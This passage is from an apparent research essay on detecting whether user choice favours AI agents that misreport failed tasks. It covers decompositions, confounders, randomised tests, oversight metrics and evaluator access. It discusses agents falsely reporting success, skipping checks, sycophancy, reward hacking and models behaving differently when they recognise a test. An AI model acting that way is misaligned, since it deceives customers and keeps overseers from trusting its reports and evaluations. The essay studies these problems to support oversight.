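Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis with 13 ways of grouping the texts into periods. With most groupings, the test still flagged three to seven verbs, but not always the same ones. "Snuck" appeared to have an advantage in almost every analysis that gave each period a similar number of examples, but in none that used periods of equal length. In simulations without selection, grouping the data raised the false alarm rate above the intended 5 percent. The test also fails to detect some real selection, for instance when people favour one form for a century and then turn against it.

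An analyst of agents would face the same choice between daily, weekly and monthly data. Weekly data usefully even out the weekend drop in office work. The analyst should choose before seeing the results, then check whether other groupings lead to the same conclusion.

Newer methods avoid some of these problems. Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, trained a neural network on simulated histories with and without selection, and the number of periods barely affected its classifications. Guerrero Montero and colleagues estimate *s* and *N* directly and can also date changes in an advantage. Their method dated Spanish spelling reforms of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries with good accuracy, using only the frequencies of the spellings. It might also show whether an agent's advantage began with a price cut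 or with a new prompt.

Rapid market growth can also bias the frequency increment test. Nishino (2013) points out in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies* that the test is unbiased only if the population size is constant and there is no sampling noise. OpenRouter's traffic grew about 23-fold in the year to September 2026, and shares probably fluctuate less in a larger market. Nishino corrects for changes in population size by comparing the variant with independent reference series. For agents, a reference series might be the split of traffic between two firms that run the same open-weight model at the same price.

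### Redesigned, new and closed agents

Showing that one agent's growth wasn't due to chance doesn't explain why the average behaviour of all agents changed, because companies also redesign, launch and close agents. The Price equation separates selection from change within lineages, but only if every agent at the end has a known ancestor at the start. Economists have a similar problem when they study why an industry becomes more productive, because firms open and close. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, split the change in an industry's average productivity into four parts, and the same arithmetic works for agents.

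Suppose four agents misreport these percentages of their failed tasks:

| Agent | Share at start | Misreported at start | Share at end | Misreported at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 40% | 4% | 20% | 3% |
| E | 40% | 6% | 50% | 5% |
| F | 20% | 2% | Closed | – |
| G | Not yet launched | – | 30% | 8% |

The usage-weighted mean rises from 4.4 to 5.5 percent, although both of the agents that survive all year become more honest. The rise of 1.1 points splits as follows:

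| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Change within survivors | Their simple average falls from 5 to 4 | −1.00 |
| Shifts between survivors | Their weighted mean was equal to the simple average and is now 0.43 above it | +0.43 |
| Entry | G's final share × (G's rate − survivors' final weighted mean) = 0.3 × (8 − 4.43) | +1.07 |
| Exit | F's starting share × (survivors' starting weighted mean − F's rate) = 0.2 × (5 − 2) | +0.60 |

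The change within survivors comes from redesign, or whatever else altered D and E. The shift between them is the part most likely to reflect selection, since users moved from D to E. However, this part can change without anyone switching. If an agent keeps 80 percent of use and cuts its misreporting from 4 to 2 percent while a small rival stays at 4, the weighted mean falls below the simple average. D and E improved by the same amount, so the 0.43 points do come from users moving.

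F's exit reflects selection if it closed because users left, but not if it closed because its owner ran into trouble with an unrelated product. F's share in the months before it closed would help tell these cases apart.

Entry is the hardest part to interpret because the 1.07 points depend both on how G's designers made it behave at launch and on how much of the market its users then gave it. In biology, a new mutation is random and usually small, so large changes take a long series of selected steps. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* stresses that a designed successor may have little in common with its parent after a single generation. A rate of 8 percent could therefore appear by design, without any history of selection. G's designers may also have copied a confident style that was already selling well elsewhere, in which case earlier selection influenced the design.

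Shorter periods help separate entry from later growth. If G had 2 percent of the market at the end of its first month, a monthly analysis would count only that 2 percent as entry and would count G's growth from 2 to 30 percent as a shift between survivors.

The estimated effect of entry also depends on the benchmark for entrants. Older methods compare them with the industry's average at the start of the period, or with the average of its start and end. Suppose every agent improves from 5 to 4 percent during the year, and a newcomer at 4 percent takes 30 percent of the market. Compared with the starting average, the newcomer seems to have lowered the mean by 0.3 points, even though its users get the same behaviour they would have got from any other agent. Melitz and Polanec's method correctly attributes none of the improvement to entry.

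The choice made a large difference in their data on Slovenian manufacturing, where productivity rose 40 to 50 percent between 1995 and 2000. Their method attributed two to three times as much of this growth to market share moving between surviving firms as the older methods did.

### When the users change

Growth can be misleading, as it was with the coronavirus variant 20E (EU1). The variant appeared in Spain in early summer 2020, and by autumn it made up 15 to 80 percent of samples in many European countries. Hodcroft, Zuber and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence and spread of a SARS-CoV-2 variant through Europe*, found no evidence that it was more transmissible. Infections were rising in Spain just as holiday travel resumed, and tourists carried the variant home hundreds of times.

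Hodcroft and colleagues checked this with a model in which 20E spread exactly as fast as other variants and gained only from returning travellers. The model reproduced the timing, with shares rising in July and August and then levelling off, but it underestimated the final share, by a factor of up to 11 in some countries. They attribute this mainly to undercounted infections among travellers, and German authorities did record about twice as many as the model had predicted. A small transmission advantage remains possible, but a large one seems unlikely because the variant stopped gaining ground in most countries once the holidays ended.

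An agent can gain share because the mix of customers changes. Suppose 30 percent of small businesses and 10 percent of large ones use a particular support agent. If those rates stay the same while small businesses grow from 20 to 60 percent of the market in eight weeks, the agent's overall share rises from 14 to 22 percent. The growth formula gives it an advantage of 0.07 a week, even though no customer has switched.

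One way to tell selection apart from a change of users is to calculate the advantage separately within each group of customers. Another is to include arrivals in the growth model. *Estimating the strength of selection for new SARS-CoV-2 variants* does this with a migration term, which lets a variant's share rise through immigration instead of selection.

The licensed OpenRouter data would allow a closer comparison, because they track each anonymous account over time. Borri and colleagues report that the average account uses more than five models and that 70 percent of accounts use at least two providers. An analyst could study only the accounts that were active throughout and see which models they moved their work to. This would still miss changes in the users behind an account, such as when a software company starts selling to a new kind of customer.

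### Traits that come with other traits

Even if the same customers switch to an agent that misreports more, they may be switching for its speed. Geneticists have the same difficulty with neighbouring stretches of DNA. Feder and colleagues note that a positive result at one position in the genome may come from selection on another that organisms always inherit with it, an effect called hitchhiking.

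In a hypothetical group of ten agents, the five fast ones have an advantage of 0.08 a week and the five slow ones 0.02, however often they misreport. If four of the fast agents and one of the slow ones misreport often, the frequent misreporters have an average advantage of 0.068, compared with 0.032 for the other five. Comparing fast agents with fast ones, and slow with slow, would show that frequent misreporting makes no difference, although the overall averages make it seem to double an agent's advantage.

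A regression makes this kind of comparison for several qualities at once:

*growth advantage = a + b × misreporting + c × capability + d × price + e × speed + f × task mix + remainder*

The coefficient *b* estimates how much faster an agent grows for each extra percentage point of misreporting, compared with agents that are alike in the other respects. If *b* were 0.01, an agent that misreported five percentage points more often would grow faster by 0.05 a week. If every fast agent misreported and no slow one did, the regression couldn't separate the effect of speed from the effect of misreporting.

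Usage records and benchmarks could supply rough versions of most of these controls. They don't cover brand reputation, advertising, default placement, the cost of switching or how pleasant an agent is to deal with, any of which could be correlated with misreporting. Benchmarks also measure capability imperfectly. If misreporting agents are better at real work in ways that the benchmarks miss, *b* will include some of the effect of that ability.

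Adding controls can hide part of the effect being measured. An agent that skips its checks and declares success will finish sooner, so a regression that holds speed constant would leave out the advantage that misreporting gains through speed. An analyst should also measure misreporting before the growth it is supposed to explain, because a fast-growing agent may attract harder tasks, fail more of them in confusing ways and misreport more as a result.

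Comparing groups of variants can give a further clue to the cause of selection. Guerrero Montero and colleagues separated verbs whose regular past tense repeats a consonant from those where it doesn't, and compared the strength of selection in the two groups. They concluded that ease of pronunciation tends to outweigh regular grammar when the two conflict. For agents, the useful division is between work customers can check and work they can't. If misreporting agents spread only because they also work quickly, they should grow faster in both kinds of work, not just where customers can't check.

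### Randomised tests, outages and forced retirements

A randomised test avoids most of these problems. Suppose the support company wants to know whether dishonesty increases renewals. It can test this without making its agent less honest, by randomly giving half its customers the current prompt and the other half a version that also tells the agent to admit when it has failed. Because assignment is random and brand and price are the same for both groups, a large difference in renewals must come from the added instruction.

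The two versions should differ as little as possible apart from the trait being tested, unlike those in OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update. The test must also run long enough for customers to discover false reports, which for a support agent may mean until the next renewal.

The company would also need about 1,450 customers per prompt to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between renewal rates of 80 and 84 percent, but it had 200. If several customers work in the same office and share their experiences, the company should give everyone in that office the same prompt.

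Outsiders can't run such tests, but unexpected outages can sometimes provide part of the same evidence. People who try a rival agent were normally already dissatisfied, so their later choices provide little evidence about everyone else. During an outage, satisfied customers have to try a rival too. An analyst could compare customers who had work to do that day with similar customers who didn't, and see how many in each group were using the rival a month later. A difference would show that trying the rival changed people's choices. To tell whether honesty was the reason, the analyst would still need to know how else the agents differed. An outage caused by a surge in demand is less useful because it happens when the agent is unusually popular.

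When a developer withdraws a model, the agents that use it change their behaviour whether or not they were doing well. Suppose 20 support companies have to replace a withdrawn model, and their agents then make half as many false reports. If the companies' renewals fall compared with those of similar companies that kept the same model, the false reports had probably been helping to win renewals. This evidence is weaker than a randomised test because the new model will differ in other ways too, and because some companies may switch early when they hear the announcement. The 20 companies also all went through the same model change, so they aren't 20 separate tests of honesty.

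### Counting variants instead of sessions

This last problem affects almost any comparison across the market. In a study of whether misreporting correlates with growth, each agent supplies one pair of numbers, its misreporting rate and its growth advantage, however many tasks it handles. A study of eight agents therefore has only eight data points, even if it covers a hundred million sessions.

The fewer the variants, the stronger a correlation must be to reach the 5 percent significance level:

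| Independent variants | Correlation must exceed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.28 |

A study of eight variants would usually miss a true correlation of 0.5, which would be a strong relationship in a market where so much else affects growth. A study would need about 29 independent variants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

Small studies can also find relationships that don't exist. An analyst who compares growth with ten unrelated traits across eight variants has about a 40 percent chance that at least one correlation will exceed 0.71 by chance.

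Few agents are independent, because many share a model. Suppose four of the eight variants are built on one model and four on another. Variants with the same model will tend to misreport at similar rates, and if the model is popular they will tend to grow together. If misreporting and growth each have a correlation of 0.8 among variants that share a model, the eight variants provide about as much information as three independent ones. With three, the required correlation between misreporting and growth is above 0.99.

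One solution is to compare related agents, such as two that run on the same model but have different prompts. They share the model's capability, so it can't explain a difference in their growth. Each pair counts as one observation. If misreporting had no effect on growth, four pairs would all point in the same direction one time in eight, so even a perfect result from four pairs is weak evidence. Six pairs would all agree only about 3 percent of the time.

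Repetition is stronger evidence of selection when the trait has arisen separately each time. One reason to think the yeast mutations were beneficial is that changes in the same genes appeared and spread independently in several populations. If false reports became more common in several unrelated families of agents, all doing work that customers can't check, the increase would be hard to attribute to one popular model. Growth in many places at once is weaker evidence. 20E rose in many countries during the same summer because tourists were bringing it back from Spain. Similarly, if an agent gains share in ten countries in the same month, a single advertising campaign may explain all the gains.

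## Which measurements over time would reveal selection, and who could make them?

Testing for selection requires data on each variant, collected in the same way every month. Five measures would cover most of what Hendrycks and his critics predict. All five are proposals, but two have partial precedents. Demirer and colleagues weighted models' capability by use, and OpenAI has compared its models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in real work. As in the Price equation, *q* is a variant's share of use, *z* is a trait such as its rate of false reports, and *w* is its relative fitness.

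| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Pattern that would signal selection | Likeliest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage-weighted mean | Σ *qz* | Monthly shares and results on a fixed test set | The mean rises although no variant's own rate does | New kinds of customer arrive and prefer different agents |
| Growth and trait | Cov(*w*, *z*) | The same, plus records of descent | The covariance is positive in most months | Agents that misreport more are also faster or cheaper |
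| Survivors and discards | Mean *z* of surviving variants − mean *z* of discarded ones | Archived copies, with dates and reasons for withdrawal | Survivors misreport more than discarded variants launched at the same time | The discarded variants ran on different models |
| Test–use gap | Rate in use − rate in tests | Matched samples of tests and real work | Variants with larger gaps gain share | Real tasks are harder than the tests |
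| Oversight index | 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) | Logs in which auditors have marked faulty actions | Configurations with a low index gain share | Better agents make subtler mistakes, which people miss more often |

The test–use gap matters because a fixed test set can miss the change. Suppose two agents each misreport 3 percent of failed tasks in tests, but in use one misreports 4 percent and the other 9 percent. If the second agent is renewed more often because of its false reports, its share of usage will grow, but the usage-weighted mean misreporting rate on the test set will stay at 3 percent.

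The oversight index is the share of faulty actions that are stopped or repaired. It is calculated from three shares. *a* is the share of faulty actions that a person or a program refuses at the approval step, *b* is the share of those getting past approval that someone interrupts, and *c* is the share of the remainder that someone successfully corrects afterwards.

Suppose one team requires manual approval for every action. It refuses 14 percent of faulty actions, interrupts 5 percent of the rest and corrects 30 percent of what is left, which gives an index of 0.43. Another team requires no advance approval but interrupts 20 percent of faulty actions and corrects 40 percent of the remainder, so its index is 0.52. A count of approvals would rank the first team higher.

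To detect resistance by the agent itself, auditors would also have to record how often somebody tried to correct it and failed.

### Measuring a trait in real use

Finding out how an agent behaves in use requires someone to read real conversations or analyze them with software. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used software to study sycophancy. The researchers sampled a million conversations from the company's chat site in March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

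An automatic grader based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly whatever the person wanted to hear. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations, but in 38 percent of those about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. Sycophancy was twice as common when people pushed back, at 18 percent compared with 9.

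These differences mean that the overall rate can change when people ask about different topics. Relationships accounted for 12 percent of the guidance conversations, so the rate for all other topics was about 7 percent. If relationships came to account for 24 percent, the overall rate would rise from 9 to about 11 percent even if the model stayed the same. An analyst can avoid this false alarm by calculating each topic's rate every month and averaging the rates using the first month's topic weights.

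The grader makes mistakes too. Anthropic's researchers revised its instructions and checked a small subset of its judgements by hand, using conversations that people had agreed to share. Suppose a grader correctly flags 80 percent of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. A true rate of 5.3 percent would then appear as 9 percent. If these error rates stay the same, they make a trend look about a quarter smaller but can't reverse it. Changing graders halfway through the year could create a false trend, so an analyst who has to change graders should run both on the same month's conversations.

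The study covers only Claude's users, who don't represent the population, and gives the rates by topic for a single period. A study of selection would need monthly rates by both topic and variant. To check for false reports, the grader would also need the agent's logs.

Anthropic also retested newer models on real conversations in which earlier ones had been sycophantic. The new model read part of the conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, and a grader judged what it wrote next. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers this a deliberately hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. However, testing only on old failures can make a new model look too good, because it may be sycophantic in conversations that its predecessors handled well. A random sample of conversations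 would be fairer for monthly retests.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a method closer to what a study of agents needs. OpenAI takes a fixed set of real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. If the task involves tools, a separate language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the project's files and a record of the original session. Every model faces the same work, even if the customers have changed. OpenAI also has a fixed test for whether a model conceals or misrepresents an obstacle that kept it from completing a task, a behavior very close to the support agent's false reports.

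### When models recognise a test

These measurements are less useful if a model can tell a test from real work. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

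A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where recognising a test shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These figures don't show the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, as *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out.

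OpenAI has measured the effect in one case. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real sessions of OpenAI's coding agent. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 84 percent of test cases and in 5 to 24 percent of real ones.

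The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they took the warning for a planted malicious instruction that they were supposed to resist. Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real cases only approximately, so some of the gap may come from differences in the tasks.

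OpenAI reports that the models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. This is encouraging for estimating the covariance, which depends on differences between variants. If a test overstated every variant's misreporting by ten points, the usage-weighted mean would be ten points too high, but Cov(*w*, *z*) would be the same. However, the gaps OpenAI found between test and real use differed by as much as 27 points between models, and errors that uneven could hide a real covariance or create a false one.

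The uneven errors are a particular problem because they may be related to growth. OpenAI finds that each generation of models is better at spotting artificial details, and new models also tend to gain share. Suppose an old agent and a new one both misreport 6 percent of failed tasks in use. In tests, the old one misreports 5 percent and the new one 2 percent, because it recognises more of the tests. As customers move to the new agent, the usage-weighted mean on the test set falls towards 2 percent, and the covariance between growth and misreporting is negative. An analyst would conclude that selection favoured honesty, even though customers were still getting false reports on 6 percent of failed tasks.

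More realistic tests help, and Anthropic now builds some of its scenarios from real internal transcripts. But according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks its models may still recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. One inconsistent response from a simulated tool can also reveal that a replayed conversation is artificial. Realism may not be enough. OpenAI found that during some capability training, its models came to reason more about how a task was graded or overseen, even in games.

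A marketplace could avoid part of the problem by using mystery shoppers, who ask an agent for something they know it can't do. They use ordinary customer accounts, so their requests reach the agent in the same way as everyone else's. If an agent misreports 2 percent of failures in the standard tests and 6 percent with mystery shoppers, the analyst should use the 6 percent figure. Mystery shopping costs more and suits only tasks where failure does no harm, so it could serve as a regular check on a larger set of cheap tests.

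### Who holds the records

| Holder | What it has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Model versions, their descent and logs from their own products | Operators' renewals and rivals' records |
| Operators | Prompts, tools, permissions, renewals and corrections | Rivals' behaviour and growth |
| Marketplaces | Sales, refunds, ratings and closures for every agent they list | Prompts and logs, unless their rules require them |
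| Routing services | Each account's use of each model | The finished agent's prompt and its success with customers |
| Outside evaluators | Comparable test results for many models | Shares of use |
| Regulators | Legal powers to request information | A regular supply of data on use |

Outside evaluators can already measure one of the two variables in the covariance for models, which is how the models behave. The security company Gray Swan runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 measures, including reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the assigned task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives reward hacking rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates differ enough that a modest shift in use would noticeably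 change the average. If a tenth of all use moved from Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the usage-weighted mean would rise by 6.2 percentage points.

Gray Swan funds its own public assessments and controls their conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, although it developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks. The larger limitation for a study of selection is that the assessments score models, and an operator's prompt could raise or lower those scores.

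### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Since autumn 2026, some evaluators have worked inside the leading companies. At Anthropic, six employees of the nonprofit METR have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need its approval to publish.

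OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Depending on the assessment, the four firms may see model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that uses rewards.

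Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four. Its team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

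Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

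These evaluators are well placed to measure traits. They could check whether a developer's tests match what its monitors find, and ask why the developer kept one candidate model and dropped another. They are much less well placed to measure growth, because METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, four months is short for a trend, and an evaluator inside one company sees only that company's share of the market.

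METR has also worked across companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The exercise covered agents the companies use themselves, so customers played no part in selecting them. Repeating the exercise every few months with the same tests could still show whether the agents developers choose for their own work are becoming more or less honest.

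### What the European Commission can request

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation it must keep and any further information needed to assess compliance. If that information isn't enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can then request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and it must protect the trade secrets it receives.

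These powers concern model providers and their duties under the Act. The Commission could probably use them to obtain internal tests for deception in a powerful model, including tests of versions the provider rejected. It would find it harder to justify a monthly request for every variant's share of use. A request to the developer of the support company's model would normally not cover the company's three prompts. The number of registered users is one of the Act's criteria for classing a model as a systemic risk, so the Commission has some reason to ask how widely people use a model, but not which prompts they use with it.

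### Identifying and keeping variants

Usage records can be combined with behaviour records only if both refer to the same variant. A marketplace could require every agent to have an identifier that changes whenever its operator changes the model, prompt, tools, surrounding software or permissions. The record for each identifier would also include the parent variant and the date of the change, much like the records of descent that Rana and Singh propose.

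An operator could do this without revealing its prompt by submitting a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes completely if even one comma changes. Two agents with the same hash almost certainly have the same prompt. A hash can't show that two prompts are nearly the same, which is why the record of the parent matters. Someone could guess a short prompt and check the guess against its hash. Operators could prevent that by adding a secret key to the calculation, but then identical prompts at two companies would have different hashes, and the record would no longer show copying between rivals.

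Archiving is harder because retesting a discarded variant requires its old tools and model as well as its prompt, which is easy to store. The archive can store the weights of an open-weight model, but once a developer shuts down a closed model, nobody outside can retest the agent. Even a model that remains on sale may behave differently two months later. The marketplace should therefore test every variant at launch, store the full responses and test it again before withdrawing it.

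The calculations can be done without publishing conversations, which makes privacy less of an obstacle. For each variant and month, an analyst needs the number of tasks, the number that failed, the rate of false reports and a few details such as price and type of customer. The marketplace could grade the conversations on its own computers and release only these totals, leaving out any group with very few customers.

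Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Operators won't want rivals to see their monthly growth, and CNA reports that developers have already sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they fear leaks. As a compromise, an outside evaluator could receive the full table under a confidentiality agreement and publish the usage-weighted mean and the covariance immediately. The figures for individual variants could follow a year or two later, when they would be less useful to competitors.

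### The smallest feasible study

One marketplace and one outside evaluator could run a useful study with 60 support agents. The agents should be grouped into 30 pairs, with both agents in a pair running on the same model under different prompts. Thirty pairs are about enough to detect a correlation of 0.5. All 60 agents should do work that customers can't easily check, since the predictions of Hendrycks and his critics differ for that kind of work.

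The study would run as follows:

1. The marketplace gives each agent an identifier, archives it and records its parent.
2. Every month for a year, the evaluator gives each agent 200 tasks that it can't complete and counts how often it reports success. Half the tasks stay the same all year. The other half are new each month, in case agents or their developers have learned the old ones.
3. Mystery shoppers try a smaller number of similar tasks through ordinary accounts.
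4. The evaluator also tests an archived open-weight agent that nobody changes. If its rate moves by more than chance allows, the test or the grader has changed.
5. The marketplace reports each agent's completed and failed tasks by type of customer, and when and why any agent closes.

Before it sees the results, the evaluator should publish its main prediction that, within a pair, the agent that misreports more in the first six months will grow faster in the last six. If an agent's true misreporting rate is 5 percent, an estimate from one month of tests could easily be off by three percentage points in either direction, but combining six months of tests would reduce that error to between one and two points.

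The year's work comes to 144,000 test runs. At an assumed 50 cents each, they would cost $72,000, not counting staff and mystery shoppers. The marketplace would have to provide its growth figures for all 60 agents, including those that closed, because no outsider can buy that data.

With these data, the evaluator could calculate the usage-weighted mean, the covariance, the difference between survivors and discards, and a rough test–use gap. The oversight index would also need operators' logs, so the smallest version could instead record which actions each agent may take without approval. Even if the result were positive, customers might have preferred something else about the agents that misreported more. The marketplace could settle that with a randomised test of an instruction to admit failure.
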